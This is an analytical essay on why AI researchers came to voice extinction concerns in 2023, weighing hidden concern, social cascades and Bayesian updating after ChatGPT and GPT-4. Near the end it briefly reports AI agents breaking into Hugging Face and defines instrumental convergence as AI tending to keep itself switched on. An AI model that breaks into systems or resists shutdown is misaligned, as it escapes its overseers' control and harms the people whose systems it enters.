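Five years before ChatGPT, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2017) argued in *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* that social pressure was keeping people from reacting to the danger of artificial general intelligence (AGI). AGI usually means AI that could match people at a wide range of tasks. Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies how to make advanced AI safe, and MIRI announced the essay in its *October 2017 Newsletter* (2017). The essay begins with an experiment about smoke.

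Latané and Darley (1968), in *Group Inhibition of Bystander Intervention in Emergencies*, had students complete a questionnaire in a room that began to fill with smoke. Of the students who were alone, 75 percent reported the smoke, compared with 10 percent of those who sat with two actors pretending to be unconcerned. The experiment was also run with eight groups of three real students. In five of those groups nobody reported the smoke, even when it became thick enough to make them cough.

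If each of the three students in a group had independently had a 75 percent chance of reporting the smoke, at least one would have done so in about 98 percent of the groups (1 − 0.25³). In fact, someone reported it in three groups out of eight, or 38 percent. Eight groups is a small sample, but the gap is much too large to be due to chance, and it shows how much the students affected one another.

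Yudkowsky's explanation was that nobody wants to look panicky. Each student tries to seem calm while glancing at the others, who are doing the same. A fire alarm gets people to leave by creating common knowledge that leaving is acceptable, even though, in his view, it is weaker evidence of fire than smoke coming from under a door. He predicted that no development in AI would ever work as such an alarm, because every sign short of AGI itself would be open to dispute. People who were waiting until they could worry without embarrassment would therefore wait until it was too late.

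He thought that people mistook their worry about disagreeing with others for doubt about the danger. As a test, he suggested that someone who believes there is a 50 percent chance of AGI within some number of years, but feels too uncertain to act, imagine that everyone on Earth shares that belief and agrees on what to do about it. If acting then feels much easier, uncertainty about the date was not what held that person back.

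Yudkowsky's theory differs from Kuran's because the hesitant researcher he describes isn't pretending, and would say even in an anonymous survey that it's too early to tell. The essay therefore gives a reason why researchers might have been less concerned than the evidence justified, but it doesn't imply that many of them were already concerned and hiding it.

His best anecdote has the same ambiguity. At a conference, he watched most of a panel of famous AI researchers agree that AGI was very far off, while two panelists stayed quiet. He then asked the panel to name the least impressive thing they were very confident AI couldn't do within two years. After a silence, one person tentatively suggested a robot putting away dishes without breaking them, and another suggested a score of 80 or 90 percent on Winograd schemas, a test of language understanding.

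Yudkowsky concluded that the panelists had been saying what was socially desirable without working out a forecast. The two who stayed quiet may have been hiding disagreement, but they may also have been unsure or had nothing to add. The panel was discussing how soon AGI would arrive, and people can disagree about that without expecting extinction.

Yudkowsky also saw social pressure in a 2017 survey, led by Katja Grace, of 352 researchers who had presented at leading machine learning conferences. Respondents gave a 50 percent chance that machines would be able to do every occupation within 121 years. A random subset, asked about every task instead, gave the same chance within 44 years. He blamed the gap on people's sense of which answer was desirable.

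Readers of the essay offered a more mundane explanation, the order of the questions. The survey had first asked the occupations group about four particular jobs, and then about one that respondents expected to be automated especially late. After giving those dates, they would naturally put "all occupations" later still. If Yudkowsky were right, social pressure could distort even survey answers, and surveys would be a poor way to find hidden concern. The question-order explanation leaves much less reason to draw that conclusion.

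### Whether people need an alarm

Four years later, Grace (2021) examined the essay's central claim in *Beyond fire alarms*. She tentatively accepted that shame about looking fearful suppresses caution, which she called the "fear shame" hypothesis. But she doubted that people wait for an alarm to free them from this shame, or that an alarm would reliably do so. In a filmed rerun of the smoke experiment, the person surrounded by calm actors stayed in the room even though a fire alarm was also ringing.

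In her view, people usually escape danger through a messy process in which evidence builds up and they discuss it. For example, someone asks whether the others can smell something, another person says yes, and a third gets up to look. A few people risk embarrassment early, which makes it easier for the rest. Being watched slows this process but doesn't stop it.

She gave examples of public concern that grew without any single alarm. A few scientists first worried about recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms, and their concern spread despite opposition from others until it led to a conference on the risks. Small groups of already worried people presumably prompted the 1976 US National Academy of Sciences report that preceded action on the ozone layer.

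In terms of Kuran's thresholds, Yudkowsky describes a group like the original ten people in Kuran's example, where one person speaking up isn't enough to get a second to join. In Grace's account, the thresholds are close enough together for people to keep joining over the years. Krueger's experience between 2013 and 2016 fits her account better, since his colleagues went from mockery to politeness without an obvious turning point.

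She also suggested how a new technology could make it easier for people to voice concerns they already had. A person who says that AI seems scary risks having their own judgment questioned, whereas someone who asks "have you seen GPT-3 though?" can point to something other than their own judgment. ChatGPT gave worried researchers a far better-known example to point to. This is probably the concealment theory's best answer to the awkward question of why people who had been hiding their concern would all have revealed it in 2023, even though open mockery had been fading since about 2016.

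Grace thought that if anything created common knowledge, it would more likely be a social change than a technical advance. Her example was the news that Stephen Hawking had called AI a problem. The extinction statement was a deliberate attempt to bring about such a change. Yudkowsky was talking about agreement on when AGI would arrive and what to do about it, and the statement covers neither, so it doesn't refute him. But it does suggest that he underestimated how much people could do to make the worry respectable without waiting for an undeniable sign.

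The smoke experiment may not be evidence of hidden fear. Grace writes that Latané and Darley favored the explanation that people fail to see the smoke as dangerous because those around them are relaxed. Students who stayed in the room reportedly said that it probably wasn't smoke. If they meant it, the other people's calm had changed what they believed, and they had no fear to hide. Researchers who saw unworried colleagues at every conference may have been sincerely reassured in the same way.

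Other evidence suggests that crowds are less passive outside the laboratory. In a cross-national study of video recordings, quoted by the podcast Skeptoid, researchers found that bystanders usually intervene in real fights, and that someone is more likely to help when more people are present. A fight is much harder to mistake for something harmless than smoke is, and the danger from AI was certainly ambiguous before 2023, so the smoke experiment is the closer comparison. However, it doesn't show that groups always suppress alarm.

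### Why stigma doesn't show how many people agreed

Evidence that colleagues mocked Krueger shows that researchers risked ridicule by speaking up. It doesn't show how many of those who stayed silent agreed with him, and it might even be slight evidence that not many did.

Suppose a researcher mentions extinction to nine colleagues. Each unworried colleague has a 30 percent chance of mocking the researcher, and secretly worried colleagues say nothing. If all nine are unworried, the chance that at least one mocks the researcher is 1 − 0.7⁹, or about 96 percent. If five of the nine are secretly worried, the chance is 1 − 0.7⁴, or about 76 percent. Mockery is likely in both cases, but a little more likely when nobody is hiding concern.

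Secretly worried people may join in the mockery to avoid suspicion. If they mock as often as everyone else, the amount of mockery can't show how many of them there are. In either case, a thousand stories like Krueger's would show that researchers had a motive to hide any concern, but wouldn't show how much concern they had.

The people who confided in Hendrycks are better evidence on this point because they expressed concern. His remarks make it likely that some industry leaders were more worried than they had said publicly. But the heads of a few companies had spent years thinking about AGI, so their views are not good evidence of what several hundred academics and engineers thought.

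### What the view predicts

Kuran's theory implies that hidden concern should show up in anonymous surveys from before ChatGPT. But rating extinction a serious possibility wouldn't by itself show that a respondent had been hiding concern, because someone who had barely thought about extinction, and had never wanted to bring it up, might say 5 percent when asked for a number. A hidden worry is one that the person would have voiced if they could have done so without consequences. The gap between anonymous and public answers should also be widest where the consequences of speaking were worst, for instance among junior researchers in departments whose leading figures ridiculed the idea of extinction risk.

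If researchers expressed little concern even when anonymous, that would be weaker evidence against Yudkowsky's account than against Hendrycks's, because Yudkowsky thought social pressure left people unsure of what they believed.

If Hendrycks's claim is right, researchers before May 2023 should also have underestimated how many of their colleagues were worried. Their guesses should then have risen sharply once the list of signatories appeared, even if private concern barely changed. If their earlier guesses were accurate, some researchers may still have censored themselves, but they would have known they were in a minority. The list could still have given them courage by showing that eminent people were in that minority too.

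The most direct confirmation would be emails, diaries and messages from before ChatGPT in which people who later signed confided a worry that they kept out of their public remarks. The best cases would pair a public dismissal with a private admission from the same month. In the Montreal thread, by contrast, Bengio made the same case to his own research group that he had made on the radio. But he was writing to colleagues and students, so he may have been guarded with them too.

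## The case that the endorsements spread concern by social proof

Researchers who were not privately concerned in 2022 could have become concerned in 2023 because of those who spoke first. On this account, Hinton's interviews and the famous signatories changed what other researchers thought as well as what they dared to say. This kind of herd behavior can arise even among people who reason carefully and have no wish to fit in.

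### Why careful people copy one another

The standard model comes from *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992). It gives the example of an academic paper submitted to one journal after another. A referee who is unsure of the paper's quality and learns that another journal rejected it has a reason to lean toward rejection. If this second referee rejects it too, a third has a stronger reason to do the same, although the second may only have been following the first.

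In the model, people decide one after another whether to accept something that is equally likely to be good or bad. Each person has a private signal, which is evidence that is right more often than not. Each also sees what earlier people chose, but not their signals.

Suppose that researchers decide in turn whether extinction from AI is a serious risk, and that each has a private signal that is right 70 percent of the time. The first person follows their own signal. The second can infer that signal from the first person's choice, and makes the same choice if their own signal matches. If the two signals differ, they cancel out. Assume for now that anyone facing such a tie follows their own signal.

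The third person may then see two earlier choices that agree. If their own signal points the other way, it is outnumbered two to one, so they ignore it. They would have made the same choice with either signal, so the fourth person learns nothing from their choice and is in the same position as the third. Everyone afterwards chooses the same way. If the first two choices differ, the third person is in the same position as the first.

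A cascade therefore begins once one side leads by two, and it can begin on the wrong side.

| Signals of the first two people | Chance | Own signal breaks ties | Coin toss breaks ties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both right | 49% | correct cascade | correct cascade |
| Both wrong | 9% | wrong cascade | wrong cascade |
| One right, one wrong | 42% | no cascade yet | no cascade yet (21%), correct cascade (10.5%), wrong cascade (10.5%) |
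| Share of cascades that are wrong | | 0.09 / 0.58, about 16% | 0.195 / 0.79, about 25% |

When the first two signals differ and no cascade starts, the next two people repeat the process, so the last row counts only the pairs that start a cascade. Bikhchandani and colleagues use the coin toss, which makes errors more common because a second person with a conflicting signal sometimes copies the first, and the third person can't tell this from real agreement.

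Under either rule, a crowd of any size is only as reliable as its first few members. With the own-signal rule, an average of 3.4 people decide before the cascade starts, and everyone after them adds no information. If 21 such people instead voted in secret, each on their own signal, the majority would be wrong less than 3 percent of the time.

A cascade rests on little information, so a small amount of new information can end it. In the coin-toss version, a public signal slightly weaker than one person's private evidence is enough to make the next person rely on their own evidence. A possible example is a New Mexico village where the share of growers planting a new hybrid corn rose from zero in 1945 to 60 percent in 1947, then fell to 3 percent in 1949 when the villagers decided that it tasted worse, although tasting the corn gave them more than a small amount of evidence. By contrast, conformity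 that rests on disapproval of dissenters gets stronger as more people join.

A respected leader speeds the process up. If the first person's signal is right 75 percent of the time and everyone else's 70 percent, the second person does best to copy the first, and so does everyone after that. The group is wrong 25 percent of the time, compared with 16 percent if everyone's signal were right 70 percent of the time and people followed their own signals at ties. Bikhchandani and colleagues conclude that anyone who wants social change should start by persuading the best-informed members of a community. The organizers of the extinction statement did something similar when they showed it first to Hinton and a few other eminent experts.

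### Availability cascades

Kuran's work supports both rival explanations. His theory of preference falsification describes people who hide what they think, while *Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation* (Kuran and Sunstein, 1999) explains how a fear can spread to people who did not have it before. The explanation builds on the availability heuristic, the habit of judging how likely something is by how easily an example comes to mind. In an *availability cascade*, people repeat a claim, the repetition makes it seem more plausible, and more people then repeat it.

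Informational and reputational cascades both spread concern, and each can feed the other. For example, two neighbors might say a waste dump is dangerous. A third has doubts but agrees aloud to avoid seeming callous. A fourth hears all three and becomes sincerely alarmed, which would not have happened if the third had been honest. Kuran and Sunstein think purely informational cascades are the exception because social pressure is rarely absent.

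Kuran and Sunstein's main example is Love Canal, a neighborhood in Niagara Falls, New York, built beside a chemical dump. In 1978, newspaper stories alarmed a resident named Lois Gibbs, who went door to door, organized protests and appeared on national television. Few residents could interpret a water test, so they got their fears from acquaintances and the press. The state paid to move 239 families, and President Carter later ordered the relocation of about 700 more. By Kuran and Sunstein's account, follow-up studies found no abnormal health trends, and people who had urged caution at the time risked being accused of joining a cover-up.

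Kuran and Sunstein call people like Gibbs "availability entrepreneurs" because they try to set off such cascades for a cause. The Center for AI Safety fits the description. *Statement on AI Extinction*, the announcement posted on a forum for effective altruists (members of a movement that tries to do the most good with its money and time), expressed the hope of bringing extinction risk "further into the overton window", the range of views that people can express without seeming extreme. Kuran and Sunstein allow that such campaigners may have selfless motives and may do good by opening debate on "long-festering though rarely articulated problems". Hendrycks believed that he was opening debate on such a problem.

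Repetition and social approval can amplify a true claim as easily as a false one. Informational cascades are somewhat more likely to be right than wrong, because they start from evidence that is right more often than wrong. In the worked example, 84 percent of cascades are correct under the own-signal rule.

### The critics of 2023

In June 2023 *MIT Technology Review* published Will Douglas Heaven's article *How existential risk became the biggest meme in AI*. The word "meme" originally meant an idea that spreads by imitation, and one section of the article is headed "The doom contagion". Meredith Whittaker, president of the messaging service Signal, told Heaven that "ghost stories are contagious" and compared the warnings to religious fervor. She saw no more evidence for the risk than there had been in 1950. François Chollet, an AI researcher at Google, said that existential risk "has always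 been a good story".

Both critics were giving opinions about why other people held a belief, and neither measured how it had spread. Some of what Heaven's interviewees said favors a different explanation. Chollet also thought that people were taking AI seriously because they had seen a sudden jump in its abilities and expected more. Andrew Ng, who had dismissed the worry in 2015, said he was keeping an open mind because rapid progress had "led scientists to rethink the risks", although he still struggled to see how AI could cause extinction.

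A simple theory of contagion also doesn't fit well with the earlier scares Heaven describes. After neural networks set records in image recognition in 2012 and the program AlphaGo won its first Go matches in 2015, Stephen Hawking, the cosmologist Martin Rees and Elon Musk all raised the alarm. Few people could spread an idea more widely, yet the researchers around Krueger were mostly annoyed. The cascade model can explain this, because people in it give more weight to someone's choice when they think that person's evidence is more reliable. Deep learning researchers could dismiss a cosmologist as an outsider, but they could not dismiss Hinton or Bengio that way.

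Other critics suspected that industry leaders were faking their fear. UnHerd's *The cynical hysteria around AI* (2023) asked why technology billionaires were "pretending to be scared", and the Pixel Envy blog post *A.I. Developers Say Their Product Creates a ‘Risk of Extinction’* called the statement self-serving. Heaven's interviewees suggested two motives. Chollet said that frightening people about a product is a good way to convince them that it is powerful. Jenna Burrell, research director at Data & Society, which studies the social impact of technology, suspected that executives facing real regulation preferred to discuss a danger that had not yet arrived.

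If these critics are right, the executives were like the insincere third neighbor at Love Canal, and the academics who followed them were sincere but misled. This is possible, but an executive's signature was a poor cue to follow. Kuran and Sunstein note that listeners discount a chemical industry spokesman who says that a dump is safe. An AI executive who calls AI dangerous is harder to interpret, because some people will take the statement as a confession and others as an advertisement. One reader of the forum announcement answered the charge of self-interest by pointing out that most of the signatories were academics. Another replied that professors benefit too, since they can sign a warning about extinction without changing anything about the harms their own work causes today. That would make signing easy for professors, but it would not mean they were copying other signatories.

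Techdirt's *2023: The Year Of AI Panic* argued that a campaign backed by effective altruists had led the idea of extinction risk to take over the AI industry, press coverage and regulation that year. It put funding for the cause at half a billion dollars, which could help explain why the message reached so many people. But AI researchers were better placed than most of the public to reject the message, so its reach alone doesn't show that they believed it.

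### What Schneier's signature conveyed

Schneier's explanation of what he meant by signing shows another problem with treating signatures as cues. A month earlier, he had told a conference that humanity's power was outgrowing its systems of governance, and had listed AI with synthetic biology and nuclear weapons as technologies that could make this worse. He had that talk in mind when he agreed to sign. In a 2018 book, he had written that he was "less worried about AI" than about the ordinary automated systems that came before it. Nothing in this history suggests that he hid a fear of extinction, adopted one from his colleagues or formed one after seeing GPT-4.

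Someone who saw Schneier's name on the list would still have counted one more expert who feared extinction. In the cascade model, early choices are useful to others because they reveal each person's evidence. When people interpret the same sentence differently, a signature no longer reveals the signer's evidence, and later readers can follow a consensus that never existed. Schneier also agreed with the guess by Lazar, Howard and Narayanan that most signatories thought runaway AI was still a way off. He concluded that he should "learn not to sign on to group statements".

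The extinction statement was unusually prone to this problem because it gave no reasons, so a researcher who saw only a signature had no argument to check. Hinton, however, explained his reasons in long interviews, and researchers could check his argument. Bikhchandani and colleagues compare their model with one in which people see one another's evidence as well as their choices. In that second model, a wrong consensus can correct itself, because each new person adds to the shared knowledge even while going along with the majority.

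### Later accounts of how the idea spread

Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) describe how a debate once confined to experts and science fiction reached governments. In September 2023, European Commission president Ursula von der Leyen repeated the phrase "risk of extinction from AI" in a speech to the European Parliament. The three researchers reviewed 81 peer-reviewed papers on existential risk from AI and found many bold, poorly supported claims, including speculative calculations of tipping points. If the academic literature was that weak, researchers who became worried after reading it may have relied on its authors' standing. But Bareis and colleagues examined what the papers assume and did not ask anyone why they believed them. Their search also ran until September 2024, so it includes papers that nobody could have read before signing.

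Grba (2025), in *Insidious Imaginaries*, notes that AI researchers have made bold predictions since the field began, partly because its core theory is vague and partly from opportunism. Palladium's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* (2026) compares fear of technological apocalypse with Christian millenarian movements, whose members expected Christ to transform the world, and finds the psychological effects on believers remarkably similar. This similarity can't show how any particular researcher came to be worried, since people with good evidence of a disaster would presumably be frightened too.

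The most direct use of cascade theory concerns a later event, Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic in September 2026 with a public warning about superintelligence. His post passed 100 million views within days. In the *Fortune* article *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, Lichtenberg (2026) compared it with similar warnings from more senior people. Jan Leike's post on leaving OpenAI in 2024 drew 6.1 million views, and Mrinank Sharma's on leaving Anthropic in February 2026 drew about a million in two days. Lichtenberg suggested that Coxon's post had spread through an availability cascade, perhaps after some accident of timing or of who shared it first, and argued that its reach was therefore no evidence that he was more credible than the others.

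Lichtenberg also offered the more ordinary explanation that Americans had turned against data centers earlier that year and were ready to hear bad news about AI. The two explanations are compatible, since a receptive audience makes a cascade easier to start. The comparison fits the spread of attention well. It is weaker evidence about belief, because people who view a post may disagree with it, and weaker still about AI researchers. Several of Coxon's colleagues publicly backed his account, but they could draw on their own knowledge from working at the company.

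### Whether the signatures formed a sequence

The cascade model requires people to act in sequence, each seeing what earlier people did. The Center for AI Safety gathered its signatures privately and released them together. Bikhchandani and colleagues suggest that hiding early choices until later can lead to better group decisions than a cascade, because it preserves each person's own evidence. The first list of 350 names therefore seems closer to a set of independent decisions than to a cascade.

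The secrecy was probably incomplete. A recruiter trying to get a hesitant professor to sign had good reason to mention that Hinton had signed, although the center has not said whether its recruiters did this. Colleagues at the same lab could also have told one another. In the model, one such name can be enough to sway a listener who thinks that signatory is slightly better informed. Hinton's views were already public, because he had been on the front pages since 1 May.

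The pause letter fits the model better because it stayed open to researchers and the public after publication, and the number of signatures grew as people saw who had already signed. Names added to the extinction statement after 30 May also fit the model better for this reason.

Several prominent researchers and executives refused to go along, so copying was clearly not automatic. LeCun kept mocking the warnings, and Aidan Gomez, chief executive of the AI company Cohere, called the discussion "an absurd use of our time". Kuran and Sunstein expect such holdouts, since people with a lot of information of their own may stay unmoved while others follow the crowd. It is harder to say whether ordinary AI researchers count as well informed. They knew a great deal about neural networks, but if Krueger is right, most of them had never thought seriously about extinction.

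Public dissent also weakens a cascade among undecided researchers. If each of the three Turing Award winners had evidence as good as any other researcher's, Hinton's and Bengio's warnings of extinction would outweigh LeCun's dismissal by one opinion. A researcher whose own evidence pointed to safety would bring the count to a tie and be free to follow that evidence. The real balance of opinion included many more people, some of whom had surely influenced one another. Still, a researcher who looked to the field's leaders for an answer in June 2023 would have found that they disagreed.

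New evidence makes a wrong cascade less likely to last. Bikhchandani and colleagues calculated the outcome after 1,000 people have chosen in turn, each with a signal that is right 75 percent of the time. The group ends up in the correct cascade 81 percent of the time with no public information, and 98 percent of the time if about ten independent public signals arrive along the way. The AI field produced far more than ten public results in 2023, but most showed what the systems could do, which is only indirect evidence about whether people could control much more powerful systems.

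A specialist in machine translation who has spent an afternoon on the question may still reasonably trust Hinton, who has spent months on it, just as patients trust doctors. The specialist's belief would be sincere, and an anonymous survey would record it as real concern, but it would add little independent evidence that Hinton's argument is right.

Signatories tended to give other reasons. Scott Niekum, who runs a robotics lab at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, told NPR that AI had progressed so fast that its threats were still uncalculated (Michigan Public, 2023). Such statements are some evidence against social proof, but few scientists would tell a reporter that they had signed because Hinton did, and people often don't notice how much others have influenced them.

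### Pressure to sign

By late May 2023 the social pressure that Krueger remembered may have reversed in some places. The center noted in its press release that "leaders from Meta have not signed", which Pixel Envy described as calling the company out by name. Kuran and Sunstein write of "reputational insurance", as when an official who thinks a chemical spill is harmless exaggerates the danger in case others later decide it was serious. A researcher who was unsure about extinction could have signed for a similar reason, since the signature would look wise if AI went badly wrong and hardly anyone would remember it otherwise.

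Kuran and Sunstein also imagine a graduate student who plays down a toxic spill in front of sceptical advisers and exaggerates it for reporters. Neither statement reflects what the student thinks. A doctoral student in AI could have been in the same position in 2023.

There is little evidence that such pressure was strong. Most AI researchers never signed the extinction statement, and nobody remarked on their absence. Within two days of signing, Schneier took back most of what his signature seemed to mean. LeCun's vocal refusal also made it easier for others to refuse. In Solomon Asch's conformity experiments, which Kuran and Sunstein cite, people often agreed with a group of actors who gave an obviously wrong answer about the length of a line. They did so much less often when even one actor disagreed with the rest. Pressure to sign is most plausible at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic,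 where the chief executives had signed, while at Meta the pressure would have been against signing.

### Traces that copying would leave

If concern spread by social proof, anonymous surveys should show little of it before the spring of 2023 and a rise after prominent people endorsed it. A rise that began with ChatGPT or GPT-4, before Hinton's warning and the open letters, would suggest that the systems themselves caused the concern. The rise should be largest among researchers who had thought least about the question, and it should cluster in the labs and subfields whose own leaders had signed, since Kuran and Sunstein expect many cascades to stay within one group.

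Researchers who adopted their concern from others should find it hard to defend without naming someone they trust. Their estimates might cluster around published ones, such as the 10 to 20 percent chance of catastrophe that Lichtenberg attributes to Hinton. Their concern should also be fragile, and could largely fade if a respected researcher changed sides. Warnings from inside the industry were still growing in 2026, which counts somewhat against the idea that concern spread this way and was fragile. But AI had also become far more capable by then, which gave researchers new reasons to worry.

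Researchers who signed to please their colleagues or employers would express more concern under their own names than they did anonymously, whereas researchers who were hiding their concern would express less.

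## The case that new AI systems changed researchers' minds

Hundreds of researchers could have become worried within the same few months without having hidden anything or copied anyone. When it starts to rain, people on a street open their umbrellas at about the same time, mostly because of the rain and not because others have. ChatGPT and GPT-4 may have had a similar effect, since researchers everywhere could try them and each conclude independently that human-level AI was closer than they had thought.

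### How one observation moves many people

Bayes' rule specifies how much a piece of evidence should change a belief. A person multiplies the odds they gave the belief beforehand by the *likelihood ratio*, which is how many times more probable the evidence is if the belief is true than if it is false.

Suppose a chatbot as good as ChatGPT had a 40 percent chance of appearing by 2022 if AI will surpass people at most tasks within 20 years, and a 10 percent chance if it won't. The likelihood ratio is 4, so someone who started at 20 percent, or odds of 1 to 4, would move to odds of 4 to 4, or 50 percent. Suppose also that GPT-4 then provides equally strong evidence, and that researchers warn the public once their own estimate reaches 50 percent. A field of 1,000 people with different starting beliefs would change as follows.

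| Researchers | Estimate before | After ChatGPT | After GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 50% | 80% | 94% |
| 150 | 20% | 50% | 80% |
| 300 | 10% | 31% | 64% |
| 500 | 2% | 8% | 25% |
| **Number warning the public** | **50** | **200** | **500** |

Each of the 1,000 people could have changed their mind alone at a computer, without influence from the others, but an outsider who saw 50 people speak, then 200, then 500 could easily mistake this for a cascade. The two cases differ in what happens to private beliefs. In Kuran's ten-person example, public opposition rose from 10 percent to 90 percent while the average private position hardly moved, whereas here the average private estimate rises from about 10 percent to 48 percent.

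The example exaggerates the effect of GPT-4. The same company built ChatGPT and GPT-4 in similar ways, so GPT-4 should have surprised people less once they had seen ChatGPT.

Researchers can also disagree about the likelihood ratio. Someone who thinks a fluent chatbot was equally probable whether or not human-level AI is near has a ratio of 1, so seeing one should not change their mind. This would explain how LeCun could use the same systems as Hinton and remain unworried.

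How much an earlier expected date for AI raises a researcher's estimate of extinction risk depends on how dangerous they think the AI would be. Suppose a researcher in the third row has always thought that AI of this kind would bring a 10 percent chance of extinction if it came within 20 years. Their estimate of the risk over that period rises from 1 percent to about 6 percent, although they have not changed their mind about how dangerous such AI would be.

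### What changed for Hinton

Hinton's case resembles that researcher's. The New Yorker's *The Philosopher of Doomsday* (2015) describes a meeting at the Royal Society in London where Hinton told Bostrom that he expected AI "no sooner than 2070". When the magazine's reporter asked whether people could control it, Hinton replied that less intelligent things had a poor record of controlling more intelligent ones, and gave a baby controlling its mother as the exception.

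Eight years later he used the same argument and the same exception in *The godfather of AI*, an interview with Lazarus (2023). By then he thought AI might become smarter than people in 20 years, or even five.

The 2015 article is unusually good evidence because nobody could have shaped it to fit the events of 2023. It supports Hinton's memory of his earlier views. DW's *AI 'godfather' quits Google and voices fears about the field* reports that he told the *New York Times* in 2023 that he had thought such AI was "30 to 50 years or even longer away". That fits the 2015 article's date of 2070, which was then 55 years away. The article also counts against the idea that he hid his concern for years, since he told a reporter openly that control would be difficult. Mockery is unlikely to have silenced him, because he had spent decades working on neural networks while most computer scientists thought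 them ridiculous.

Geoffrey Hinton told Lazarus that he had "always kind of ignored the existential threat" until a Google language model called PaLM shocked him by explaining why a joke was funny. He had also been comparing such models with the brain. In Brown's *Why neural net pioneer Geoffrey Hinton is sounding the alarm on AI*, he argued that they have far fewer connections than a brain but hold perhaps a thousand times as much knowledge as a person, and that copies of a model can share whatever one of them learns.

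Hinton said on a panel that October that he had had an "epiphany" in the spring while thinking about energy-efficient analog computing. The panel was recorded by CBMM (2023), a research center on intelligence at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). For 50 years he had believed that making AI more like the brain would improve it, but he now suspected that digital systems were a better form of intelligence. So he was reacting partly to his employer's model and his own research, not only to the chatbots that the public was trying.

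He may have been privately alarmed for some time before he warned the public. He told Lazarus in early May that he had been unable to sleep for months, and that anyone who works for an organization censors themselves to some extent. But that would be a gap of months, and the theory that researchers had been hiding their concern usually implies a gap of years.

### What changed for Bengio

Bengio started from an even longer timeline, having thought that human-level AI was decades to centuries away. In August 2023 he wrote in *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks* that he now expected it in 5 to 20 years, with 90 percent confidence.

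By his account, he first looked for ChatGPT's failures and found some. Within a month or two, he was increasingly impressed by its mastery of language. GPT-4 was then clearly better at deliberate reasoning, an ability he had been trying to build into neural networks for years. He had argued in his papers that existing designs lacked ingredients needed for such reasoning, but GPT-4 seemed to have improved mainly through more computing power and better or longer training. The remaining gap looked small to him because he had spent over two years on a training method that he thought might close it.

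These details make Bengio's account more credible than a general remark about rapid progress, because anyone can look up what he had argued in his papers. His memory of his feelings is harder to check. Time interviewed him that August and described his reaction to encountering ChatGPT as "visceral", which sounds more sudden than the gradual change he describes in his own essay.

Bengio credits Hinton with one step in his reasoning. In a talk in Cambridge that May, Hinton argued that AI built on the principles of human intelligence would automatically surpass it, because computers can share what they learn much faster than people can talk. This talk cannot have started Bengio's concern, since he had signed the pause letter in March. He also took from Hinton an argument he could evaluate for himself, rather than worrying just because Hinton did.

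### Hidden worries and avoided ones

Bengio had known the case for concern long before. He says in *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks* that he had been interested in the topic for about a decade. He read Russell's 2019 book before it came out and understood its argument intellectually, but kept feeling good about his work, "somehow looking the other way". He told Turner, in *Humanity faces a 'catastrophic' future if we don’t regulate AI*, that he had known there were bad scenarios but "thought we'd figure it out".

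His explanation is that people want to see themselves as good and their work as useful. The thought that their work might be destructive is painful, so they brush it aside or take comfort in reassuring arguments. This is *motivated avoidance*, which means not examining a question because the answer might be unwelcome.

People who hide a worry and people who avoid thinking about it both stay silent, but they would answer an anonymous survey differently. Someone hiding a worry knows about it and would report it if they trusted the survey. Someone avoiding the question would sincerely say that the danger is remote. Anonymity removes the need to protect one's standing with colleagues, which is why people hide a worry, but they avoid one to protect their opinion of themselves, and anonymity doesn't change that. In an anonymous survey in 2019, Bengio would presumably have answered that human-level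 AI was too far off to be an urgent danger, in which case he was not falsifying his preferences.

Avoidance also helps explain how his views could change so much in a few months. He lists three arguments that had reassured him: human-level AI was a long way off, society would benefit greatly from weaker systems before then, and nobody could design safety measures for a technology that would probably look nothing like current methods. The second and third depended on the first, so none of them reassured him once he thought human-level AI might be near.

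The distinction is not always clear. Bengio also told Turner that it is hard to "go against your own church", which suggests that loyalty to his colleagues mattered as well as his opinion of himself.

A writer on a forum for effective altruists describes a similar delay in *The swarm has made me feel AI risk in my bones*. In 2022 the writer found Yudkowsky's arguments for catastrophe intellectually convincing but did little about them. The danger felt real only after OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July 2026. This is one account, by someone who may not be an AI researcher, but it shows that an event can change how seriously a person takes an argument they have known for years.

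### How many researchers had thought about it

Many researchers may never have come across the question of extinction risk, in which case they could not have been avoiding it. When Krueger arrived in Montreal in 2013, he expected that the experts had good reasons not to worry, were looking forward to AI replacing humanity, or had not thought about it. He met some researchers who welcomed replacement, but most hadn't really thought about it. His labmates seemed surprised that he had a view at all.

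If this was true of the whole field, there was little private concern to reveal. Imagine again that 50 of 1,000 researchers warn of extinction one year and 400 do so the next. If 800 of the 1,000 had never considered the question, only 200 had a view they could have been hiding, and 50 of those were already giving warnings. At most 150 of the 350 who joined them could have been hiding their concern, so at least 200 must have formed it recently.

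Krueger is describing one research group from memory, and he might not have been able to tell a colleague who was hiding a worry from one who had never had it. His observation also predates Bostrom's book and the long email argument in Montreal, after which his colleagues could hardly have missed the question. By 2022, many researchers who "hadn't thought about it" had probably heard of the idea and quickly dismissed it.

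For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) surveyed AI experts after the 2023 warnings. Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, and received 111 responses. About two-thirds of the respondents were academics, 16 percent worked in industry and 9 percent were AI safety researchers. People already interested in safety may have been more likely to reply.

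Respondents rated how well they knew four terms from machine learning and four from AI safety. Sixty-three percent of all respondents had never heard of "instrumental convergence" or had only heard the name. The term refers to the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue the same subgoals, such as staying switched on. This idea is central to many arguments that people could lose control of AI. A third of respondents knew equally little about the alignment problem, which is how to make AI systems reliably pursue what people want. The survey followed a year or more of front-page warnings, so researchers probably knew even less before 2023.

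Field also asked how far respondents agreed with nine statements about AI. Those who knew less about safety tended to be less concerned. For example, 41 percent of those unfamiliar with "scalable oversight" (ways to supervise systems more capable than people) agreed that "we can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly", compared with 15 percent of those familiar with it.

The overall relationship was weak, however. Familiarity with instrumental convergence had a correlation of −0.23 with the view that people overstate catastrophic risks, accounting for only about 5 percent of the variation in that view. The ten or so safety researchers may have produced much of this correlation, because they knew the terms and were far more concerned than the other groups. It is also unclear whether familiarity or concern came first, since people who are already worried have more reason to read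 about safety.

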